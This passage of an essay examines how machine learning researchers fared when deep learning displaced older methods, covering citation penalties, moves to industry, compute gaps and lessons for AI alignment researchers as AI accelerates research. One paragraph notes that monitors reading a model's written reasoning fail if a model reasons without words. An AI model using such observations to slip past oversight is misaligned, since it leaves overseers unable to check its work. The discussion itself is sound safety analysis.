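The results also depend on which conferences are counted. ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, attracted the group's most adaptable members. Only 65 of the 5,359 submitted papers to the first ICLR, but they contributed to 77% of the papers accepted. Adding ICLR papers reduced the penalty for ten points from 1.8 to 1.5 percentile points. Papers at vision, speech and language conferences are still excluded, so a kernel specialist who moved into vision and published only at vision conferences would look the same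 as one who quit.

### The pivot penalty

These results seem to conflict with "The pivot penalty in research", which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They found that a paper's impact tends to fall the further its authors move from their previous work. If that is true in general, machine learning researchers should have been better off continuing their earlier work.

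An anonymous evaluator of an earlier version of the paper, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised its data and broad scope. The evaluator also thought the paper had not explored the benefits of changing direction enough, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals wanted might explain some of the penalty. These concerns are reasonable because a researcher who changes subject may need several years to produce good work, and an average over all changes of direction combines moves into booming fields with moves into declining ones.

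Other research on biomedicine also supports staying. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when researchers' specialisation rose by one standard deviation, their papers received about 26% more citations. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, but specialising did not hurt at any career stage in the data.

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that expertise usually helps researchers, but helps less when their field's standard method changes. That would explain why the penalty for persistence in machine learning appeared only after 2013. It doesn't explain why staying close to earlier work brought no extra citations per paper at ICML and NeurIPS even before then.

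The way conferences choose papers may account for the rest. ICML and NeurIPS reject most submissions. If a kernel specialist's first neural network paper was poor, it probably wasn't published there, so it lowered the author's productivity but not their average impact. In a study covering many journals, the same paper could have appeared somewhere less selective and counted as a poorly cited change of direction. If so, changing direction hurt researchers in both studies, but in machine learning much of the harm showed up as fewer published papers. Bao and colleagues accept that selection by reviewers may explain part of their result, though they can't measure it without the rejected papers.

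Career stage could also matter. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive scientists changed topics less than average in their first 12 years or so, but more than average later. They suggest frequent early changes may be a sign that someone's research isn't going well. They compared different people, whereas Bao and colleagues compared different years of the same person's career. Both findings can be true if productive senior scientists run several projects and each new one briefly slows them down.

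### Whether older scientists hold out

The main changes in speech and vision took only a few years, so deep learning spread much too fast for Planck's principle to explain it. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. Age could still have affected who adapted to deep learning, though.

Historical tests give the principle little support. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. A large majority had accepted it by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, and the older scientists among them had done so as quickly as the younger ones. The small group who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average.

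Peter Messeri (1988) found a more surprising pattern in geology when he studied how early 96 North American earth scientists adopted the idea that large sections of the earth's crust move. Those who adopted it by 1963, while most colleagues still rejected it, were about 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. After strong new evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, so scientists with secure positions risk less by doing it. Once the theory is respectable, younger scientists have more to gain from adopting it.

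Deep learning fits this account quite well. Before 2012 neural networks were unfashionable, and some of their most prominent supporters, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had worked on them since the 1980s. After AlexNet, a student risked little by choosing to work on neural networks. But a handful of well-known researchers is not enough to establish an age pattern, and Bao and colleagues did not measure who adopted neural networks first.

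Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a different part of Planck's idea. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their subfields with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In an earlier version of the paper, the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6%. Much of the new work came from people in other fields, and it was unusually likely to be highly cited.

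Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who apparently had not kept them out by controlling grants or journals. But after an eminent scientist died, fewer outsiders came in when the scientist's close collaborators could influence funding and publication. Azoulay and colleagues chose biomedicine because it was developing within a settled framework. They note that tests have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary changes, and suggest that scientists soon lose too much by ignoring a revolutionary idea.

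That distinction reconciles most of these findings. In a settled field, nothing forces the leading researchers to change, and newcomers may avoid competing with them. When a benchmark shows that a new method is far better, as AlexNet's result did in vision, the leaders' reputation protects them much less. Both young and old researchers then have a reason to change, but those with a productive research programme give up more papers by leaving it. How much someone has invested in the old work is then what matters, and age is only a rough guide to that.

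Younger researchers may still be more open to new ideas in everyday work. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen studied biomedical papers and found that researchers early in their careers were more likely to try newer ideas, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. Most new ideas are far less important than deep learning, so an established scientist loses little by ignoring one.

Bao and colleagues argue that deep learning created openings like those that followed the deaths in biomedicine, except that the established researchers were still there. Their citation measure is a ranking, so when persistent authors fell, others must have risen. These could have been newcomers or established researchers who had adapted. The share of first-time authors at ICML and NeurIPS did not jump in the first few years after 2013, which suggests newcomers didn't suddenly push out the older group.

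### What a study of exits would need

A study of exits could compare specialists in displaced methods, such as kernels or part models, with a comparison group from the same field, both before and after the change. The estimate would then be

effect = (Dₐ − D_b) − (Cₐ − C_b)

where D is the share of the displaced group who left, C is the same share for the comparison group, and the letters a and b mean after and before the change. If departures rose from 20% to 30% among kernel specialists and from 18% to 23% among the others, the change of method would account for five percentage points.

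Such a study needs large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even a simple comparison of departure rates of 30% and 25% would need about 1,250 people in each group. The teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest had only 25 people in total. Jurgens's 5,403 language researchers would be enough if someone sorted them by method and repeated the count for an earlier period.

Defining an exit is harder. The researchers Bao and colleagues followed published at the two conferences in only about three of the 20 years on average, so a gap of two or three years is weak evidence that someone left. Retirement also looks like an exit. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* shows that after age 50 a growing share of professors do less research or stop publishing, while those who remain active publish about as much as before. The study would therefore have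 to compare people of similar age and check employment records to separate those who left research from those who continued it inside a company.

Finding the leavers automatically doesn't work well yet. Bao and colleagues tried to trace 40 of them through a public archive of preprints, but about two thirds of the searches returned at least three people. Tracing a random sample by hand would be slow but manageable. With a sample of 300, researchers could estimate, to within about six percentage points, what share of leavers were still doing research. They could also ask them why they had left, which publication records can't show.

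## The move from universities to companies and the compute gap

AI researchers left universities for companies at a growing rate after 2010, according to job records, which also cover people who no longer publish. Those who left were mostly young and often highly cited, and their pay rose sharply. This suggests that they left more because companies wanted new skills than because their old skills had become obsolete. But nobody has tracked the specialists in displaced methods as a group, so it is unclear how many of them got jobs like these.

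### Payroll records of 42,000 researchers

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US Census Bureau job records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. A paper gives its author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address, so one name can fit many people. The team listed everyone with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution, found the institution in the Bureau's register of employers, and looked for a candidate on the institution's payroll within two years of publication. They matched 63% of the author entries this way.

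They defined an AI researcher as someone who published most often on one of seven subjects, including machine learning, computer vision, language processing and mathematical optimisation. Speech recognition is not one of the seven, so their data probably leaves out many of the first researchers whom deep learning displaced.

By this count, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The median age in industry fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at 42. Pay rose most at the top, mainly after AlexNet. In 2015 dollars, a researcher at the 99th percentile in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay at the same percentile in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

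The rise from 48% to 68% probably overstates the effect of deep learning. In the team's counts for five-year periods, industry's share of AI researchers rose from about 48% to 65%, but its share of scientists in all fields also rose, from about 43% to 58%. One likely reason is that a person counts as a researcher from their first paper onwards. A student who writes one paper and then spends ten years programming for a bank counts towards industry's share for all ten years. "Industry" here also means any employer other than a college or university, including hospitals. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers working in universities roughly tripled, from 3,800 to 12,000.

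The share of university researchers who leave each year is a better measure of movement. It rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. For those under 40 it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, and for older researchers from 0.8% to 1.1%. If the 2021 rates continued for five years, about 29% of the younger group would leave, compared with 5% of the older one. Some who stayed also worked for companies. The share of university AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and these figures leave out most consulting.

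### Where new PhDs went

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 authors from 89 computer science conferences to online job profiles. Among PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% for the class of 2005 to 47% for the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent job, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

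| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI and closely related fields | All of computer science |
| Country | United States | Worldwide; about 45% had lived or worked in the US |
| Source of job information | Employers' payroll records | Profiles that people write themselves |
| People behind the main figure | Everyone employed, at any age | PhDs three years after graduating |
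| Share in industry | 48% in 2001, 68% in 2019 | 39% for the class of 2005, 53% for the class of 2020 |
| Likely gaps | Consultants and some students on stipends | People without a profile |

The 68% and 53% figures are compatible because the first covers a whole workforce, including people who left universities long ago, and the second covers one year's graduates.

Both figures may include people who no longer do research. In the first year after their highest degree, 54% of the computer science authors worked in industry. Of all the authors, only 8% were research scientists that year, and 27% were engineers. Some engineers do research, but many probably don't, so some of the people who moved to companies also left research.

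### Who moved and what they did next

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked 60,701 researchers between 2000 and 2020 using the employers named on their AI papers. About 8% moved from a university to a company. Those who moved averaged about three times as many citations as those who stayed, and they tended to move early in their careers. A quarter of all job moves from the five top-ranked universities were to companies, and Google was the main destination.

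Later work found the same pattern. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain and other colleagues, reports that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the next year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

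Most of those who moved published much less afterwards. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with people who moved between universities, to remove the effect of changing jobs. Three years after the move, people in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, or about 0.7 a year for someone who had published two. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. They obtained about six times as many patents, though they had started from only about one every 17 years.

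Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall of 57% after five years when they compared people who joined the six large companies with people who took tenure-track posts. The fall was smaller for AI papers (46%) than for other computer science papers (65%). Some of the fall may be a return to normal, because many who joined the companies had published unusually fast just before moving.

The effect on citations is less clear. Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each mover with a similar researcher who had stayed. The movers' citation rank rose by about eight percentile points after the move, then fell by 0.7 points a year relative to the researchers who stayed. At that rate, the advantage would last about 11 years. The 2025 paper reports lower novelty and impact after a move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the large companies became less likely to publish any cited work but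 more likely to publish a very highly cited AI paper. These results could be consistent if companies release fewer papers and choose the ones most likely to attract attention.

### What a university laboratory can train

Besides pay, companies offered researchers computers. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for an experiment. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. The survey was small and spread partly by word of mouth, but its figure of four processors matches the median that Hao and colleagues found in papers on foundation models.

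More recent figures show university hardware improving, but much more slowly than that of the leading companies. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected hardware details from 13,921 language-processing papers. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median combined speed of the processors used rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four Nvidia A100s, a common research processor. This 14-fold rise includes papers from companies, which tended to have more hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the total computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, or about 3,000-fold in five years. Total computation also depends on how long training runs last, but longer runs could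 explain only a small part of the difference.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a new training method on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. The model's developers trained it on 64 processors for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on various machines and calculated how long the whole run would take. With four A100s, it would take 41 days on default settings, or 18 days with the best combination they found of known ways to save time and memory. The table gives their best times in days for models of different sizes.

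| Weights in the model | Four desktop processors (RTX 3090) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024. Many laboratories could train Pythia-1B once on such a machine, which would take 18 days, but a fair test needs several runs. Training the model three times with the new method and three times with the old one would take 108 days. The same test with the 410-million-weight model would take 72 days, so a student could finish it in about a term. One professor at an American liberal arts college had only four desktop processors, on which the smaller test would take 210 days.

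An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the 18-day run uses at most

4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 18 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

The largest training run with a known size in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 260,000 times as many, and the four A100s would need nearly 13,000 years to do them. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with the formula

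cost = operations / (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Grok 4's training run would cost about $700 million, assuming that a company pays $2 per processor-hour and achieves 40% of the processors' peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is in line with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates and puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Total spending is much higher. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

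A vision researcher whose methods had lost to AlexNet could learn the new method by repeating the AlexNet experiment, but a language researcher at a university today doesn't have enough compute to repeat the training of a leading model. Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Many researchers can still do influential work with modest hardware. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the computing capacity but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. Ten times as much capacity was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. These figures leave out projects that people abandoned or never started because they lacked the computers.

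### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers free access to shared computers. Allen and Taufer (2026) describe the two main US programmes in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), offers small, quickly approved allocations suited to a first project, and larger ones that researchers compete for. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

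ACCESS and NAIRR are both in transition. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre for NAIRR, which is now working out how a permanent national resource will run. The award covers setting up the centre and is not the full budget for public AI computing, but at the rate Anthropic was spending that quarter, $35 million would last about eight hours.

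The benefits also go mainly to researchers who already have more resources. From 2014 to 2023, people at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of these national systems and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere often have less help writing applications and less time free from teaching. Hardware funding has also become harder to get, since the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and the success rate for applicants fell from 26% to 19%.

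Some countries have built more computing capacity for their universities. Khandelwal and colleagues report that a Swiss programme was to provide the country's universities with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia generation after the A100. A laboratory could easily run the Pythia experiments on these machines, though it would have to share them with every other university in the country.

### Whether old skills pushed or new skills pulled

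Researchers could have moved to companies because their old skills had lost value or because their new skills had gained it. If lost value was the main reason, the people most committed to older methods should have left universities, often for jobs that paid little more. If demand for new skills was the main reason, most of the people who left should have had those skills, and employers should have paid extra for them.

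The evidence on pay favours the second explanation. Three years after AI researchers moved to industry, their earnings had risen 63% more than those of colleagues who had moved between universities. For scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%. A researcher whose skills had lost value could have accepted a company's offer for that reason, but the loss would not have led the company to offer more.

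Miserocchi and colleagues used submissions to ICLR to test employers' demand more directly. Many papers there get middling ratings, and whether the editors accept them is partly luck. The team compared accepted and rejected authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not yet work at one of the six large companies. They gave more weight to rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in ratings, age, education and job history. Accepted authors were about three percentage points more likely to work at one of the six companies after a year, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely after two to three years. For students and postdocs, the difference reached 9.4 points by the third year.

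The two groups had similar backgrounds, so a loss of old skills can't explain why the accepted authors moved more. Acceptance made their ability easier for employers to see and gave them a chance to meet recruiters at the conference. Accepted papers still had slightly higher average ratings after the adjustment, so the match was not perfect. Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on men's chances of a job at the large companies, while for women it mainly improved their chances of a tenure-track post.

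Demand for AI skills was concentrated in a few companies. When academics published an AI paper, their chance of moving to one of the six companies in the next year rose by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points after a paper in another area of computer science. But their chance of moving to a company of any kind rose by 0.4 points after an AI paper and 0.7 points after a paper in another area. Many companies evidently wanted computer scientists whether or not they worked on AI.

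Young researchers may have moved to companies more often because they had the new skills, but they were also less likely to have a permanent post to give up. A tenured professor whose method had become obsolete could stay, teach and lose research students without appearing in a study of job moves, so the fact that few older researchers left doesn't show that their skills had kept their value.

Access to computers probably made the new skills more valuable in large companies than elsewhere. After 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the yearly rate at which university researchers under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while their moves to other firms stayed at about 2.6%. Those large firms had the data and hardware to use Transformers fully. They also paid well, so it's unclear from these figures how much the computers attracted researchers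 and how much the salaries did.

### Whether displaced specialists moved as often

The closest available comparison suggests that researchers who worked on deep learning moved to companies more often than others. Jurowetzki and colleagues marked each researcher in each year according to whether they had published a deep learning paper, then estimated how this changed the chance of moving the next year. In their model, a coefficient b multiplies the chance of moving by eᵇ at any given moment. The coefficient was 0.568 with basic controls and 0.177 after they also accounted for citations, output and co-authors:

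e^0.568 ≈ 1.76 and e^0.177 ≈ 1.19

If 2% of other researchers moved to companies in a given year, about 3.5% of similar deep learning researchers would have moved by the first estimate and 2.4% by the second. The second is lower partly because deep learning researchers were more highly cited, and companies preferred highly cited people. But they may have been cited more because they worked on a booming subject. If so, the second estimate understates the advantage of having the new skills.

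Neither estimate compares neural network specialists with people from displaced methods. The comparison group included people who used machine learning in medicine or engineering and had not built careers on kernels or handcrafted features. A kernel specialist who published a first deep learning paper in 2015 and joined Google in 2016 would count as a deep learning researcher. People from displaced methods who retrained successfully therefore increase the measured advantage of deep learning.

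The study also leaves out anyone whose last recorded paper appeared before 2015, or whose record covers less than five years. A speech or vision specialist who stopped publishing in 2013 would be missing, whether they had joined a company or left research. The payroll data of Akcigit and colleagues could fill this gap if someone sorted the researchers by the methods in their pre-2012 papers. A fall in pay or a move to a job outside computing would be much better evidence that old skills had lost their value than a break in a publication list.

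## How far the record applies to AI alignment researchers

Judging by what happened in speech, vision, translation and language processing, if companies replaced LLMs with a different kind of AI system, most established alignment researchers would keep doing research, but much of their detailed knowledge of LLMs would lose its value. This forecast is less reliable if AI systems take over the research itself, because none of the earlier specialists faced that.

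### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class forecast takes the typical outcome of similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjusts it for known differences. Starting with past cases guards against overoptimism, which is common because people who start from the details of their own situation can usually find reasons to expect a better result than average.

The best starting figure comes from language researchers, who faced the same kind of model that alignment researchers now study. Of the established language researchers Jurgens tracked, 77% published in the field again after 2020. If the same share held for 200 established alignment researchers, 154 would publish in the field again over the next six years. Some of the other 46 would have stopped anyway.

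The estimate depends heavily on the choice of cases. Specialists in boosted trees could keep their methods for about 12 years after AlexNet, but parsing almost disappeared from a leading language conference in five years. An alignment researcher who studies the inner workings of Transformers could end up like the parsing specialists if companies stopped using Transformers. A researcher who tests whether models mislead their users is more like the translation researchers who studied evaluation, which remained useful through two changes of method.

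### Adjusting for the differences

Alignment is a much smaller field than language processing. Samuel Bowman, who moved from language processing to alignment, said that many of the people who called their work alignment research were at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a few smaller nonprofits (Potts, 2023, *Podcast episode*). New methods can spread quickly in a group like this, as they did among speech laboratories that exchanged interns and visitors. But with so few employers, one company's decision to cut a team could affect a large share of the field. This makes the forecast more uncertain, and somewhat worse for people who couldn't easily move into general machine learning.

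Alignment also lacks a benchmark that could settle a dispute as quickly as ImageNet did. Bowman divides building an AI system into teaching it about the world (capabilities) and getting it to do what people want (alignment). With BERT, the second part could be as simple as fine-tuning the model to label pairs of sentences, and anyone could count the wrong labels. It is much harder to score whether a more capable future system will do what people want in untested situations.

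In 2022 Bowman helped with a contest to find warning signs, in the form of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers gave out several third prizes but no first prize, because no entry revealed something important enough to change how people think about scaling. Without decisive scores, alignment researchers could probably keep an old method for longer than vision researchers did. That would help their careers in the short run, but they could also spend years on a method without finding out that it doesn't work.

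The forecast is worse for outsiders because they depend on companies for access to models. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

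Language researchers had a milder version of this problem with GPT-3. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that some colleagues dismissed studies of it as "API science", meaning experiments on a product that nobody could reproduce. If one company kept a new kind of system internal for its first year, outside researchers would lose that year of retraining, while the company's staff would gain experience.

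Demand from employers probably improves the forecast for alignment researchers. Neural networks took over the work of mixture-model specialists and feature engineers, but a new kind of AI system would still need people to make it do what its designers intend. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, so at least one company wants people with these skills. Outsiders can't easily tell how deep the commitment goes. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

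Retraining need not take long. Bowman began at Stanford as a phonologist, studying the sound patterns of language, and switched after early results on neural networks, including those in a guest lecture by Richard Socher, convinced him that he had something to contribute. Shared software has since made such a switch quicker. But people may have to retrain often. Six months of learning takes up an eighth of a method's useful life if the method lasts four years, and a quarter if progress doubles and it lasts only two. Julie Kallini, who started a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, responded to the uncertainty by making sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning, and thought it unwise to specialise only in passing trends in LLMs.

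### What language researchers brought to alignment

The moves from language processing into alignment show which skills alignment groups have found useful. Bowman brought experience in building datasets and in doubting high scores. As a student, he wanted to test whether neural networks could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but the best existing dataset had about a hundred examples. He and his colleagues paid online workers to write new sentences, and explained contradiction by asking whether two sentences could both be captions for the same photograph. They didn't show the workers the photographs, because the workers might have relied on details missing from the network's input. They collected most of the roughly 500,000 sentence pairs in eight to ten weeks.

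Networks soon did well on this dataset, but Bowman worried that they had only memorised facts about everyday scenes, such as that dogs and Frisbees are usually outdoors. For the next version, his team took sentences from ten kinds of source and kept five of them out of the training data. To his surprise, the networks did about as well on those five. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only in familiar tests faces much the same problem, and would also need to be willing to report it if the suspicion proved wrong.

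Bowman told Quanta that he had often checked the results submitted to a benchmark's public ranking, and noticed that more and more of them came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale. He began to ask what would happen if this continued for a few years. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that language researchers were playing down what their systems could do, which made it harder to prepare for more powerful ones. Bowman introduced the paper to alignment researchers as a way to bring AI risk to his own field. Potts had some sympathy for playing things down, since he gets messages from people who want to judge job applications with a model trained on film reviews. Bowman replied that he was addressing researchers, who should report both strengths and weaknesses accurately.

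Michael's account covers why he moved more than what he brought. He wasn't interested in the race to beat benchmarks with bigger models, and GPT-3 made him think about the implications of a system that could in theory do anything. Before moving, he had written a paper-length reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that models trained only on text can't learn meaning, and had asked Bender to correct his misunderstandings of the argument. He had also led the 2022 survey of language researchers' beliefs. By 2025 he was running a safety, evaluations and alignment laboratory at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Bowman has led a technical safety division at Anthropic.

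These two successful people entered a field where they were wanted, and Bowman already had a professorship. Their experience suggests that skill in measurement and careful argument carries over well between neighbouring fields. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to alignment researchers who had to leave, although those who design tests could probably find similar work elsewhere in AI.

### When AI does the research

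The strongest objection to using this record is that the earlier researchers could learn the methods that displaced them. A speech specialist could learn to train a neural network, but an alignment researcher displaced by an AI system that runs experiments all night can't learn to work the way it does.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

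Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come from better ideas as well as from more training compute, and only the ideas have sped up, so they must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

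rate of new ideas ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of new ideas takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises that last estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Both figures are very uncertain, but on either one, a task that used to take a researcher two weeks might now take little more than a day.

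This is still different from replacing the researcher. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude, the company's AI model, did well when someone specified the experiment but much worse when it had to choose the goals. At Anthropic, junior employees usually carry out tasks that others have specified, while the most senior decide which problems to work on. If that pattern holds in alignment, newcomers will be the first to lose work. In language processing, by contrast, students halfway through a thesis were among the worst affected. Newcomers might also miss the practice that taught earlier researchers to choose problems.

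### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer science has an early example of AI overturning an idea that specialists had built on. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and every extra switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed to solve these puzzles must also grow exponentially in the worst case, whatever the method. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that the company checked using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

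Many researchers had proved results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then problem X is hard", typically by showing how to translate the switch puzzle into X, so that a fast method for X would also solve the puzzle quickly. Those proofs are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think that X is hard. They don't show that X is easy either, because a fast method for the puzzle doesn't automatically solve X. Specialists therefore kept their skill at translating one problem into another but lost the conclusions of years of work.

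The same specialists were then in demand. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one. OpenAI did not pay them. Universities still have to choose whom to hire and promote, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote a post in *Computational Complexity* that November about how universities should now judge theorists.

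Alignment researchers could lose results in the same way if many of them rely on one assumption. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model does its important reasoning in writing. A new design that reasoned without words would undermine every such monitor, however well it had worked before. Alignment also has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because nobody has formally defined what it means to do what people intend. People would therefore have to check AI-produced alignment research more carefully than an AI-produced proof.

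### Whether alignment skills will last

Bowman argues that alignment skills will last because the problem will outlast current models. He set up his alignment group at New York University to work on questions that don't depend on weaknesses newer models will predictably lose. Even a system that knew how to do everything people wanted would need a reliable way to be told what that was. Potts objected that this sounded like what everyone who builds AI systems already does. If he is right, general engineers could do the work without alignment specialists. Bowman's best answer is that researchers who extrapolate to more capable systems find different technical problems from those who are improving a current product. This is a good reason to expect the questions to last, but it doesn't show that people will be the ones answering them.

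The gap in judgement that Anthropic describes is better evidence for the value of human skills, at least for now. The main reply is that the gap may close soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

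Cotra goes further and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case, no human skill would keep its value for long. The best objections are that METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers, and that ideas become harder to find in Cotra's own model, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the present pace. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, also reports that some observers see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing tools. METR's findings suggest that this view understates the change, but a straight extrapolation from one year at one company is weak evidence too.

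Skill in running well-specified experiments seems likely to lose value first. Skill in choosing problems and checking results should stay valuable longer, partly because people have a reason not to let an AI system certify its own safety. Independent reviewers can also reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Human checking will stay valuable only if companies give reviewers enough access and time, and if people can still follow the work.

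### Harm to careers and harm to the work

Even if alignment researchers all kept their jobs, the field could lose time it needed. If 200 researchers each spent six months learning about a new kind of system, they would lose 100 person-years of work. If AI were advancing twice as fast as before, it would progress as much in those six months as it used to in a year. When speech researchers took a few years to switch, dictation software improved a little later than it might have. A similar delay in alignment could mean that companies release a system before anyone knows how to test it properly.

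If AI systems became good at alignment research and people could verify the results, many alignment specialists might lose their jobs just as the problem they cared about was being solved. Someone who chose the field mainly to reduce the risk from AI might accept that.

Moving to a company can help a researcher's career while reducing what they share with the field. AI researchers who left universities for industry published much less afterwards. An alignment researcher who made the same move might do better work with better models, but researchers elsewhere could build only on what the company allowed that researcher to publish.
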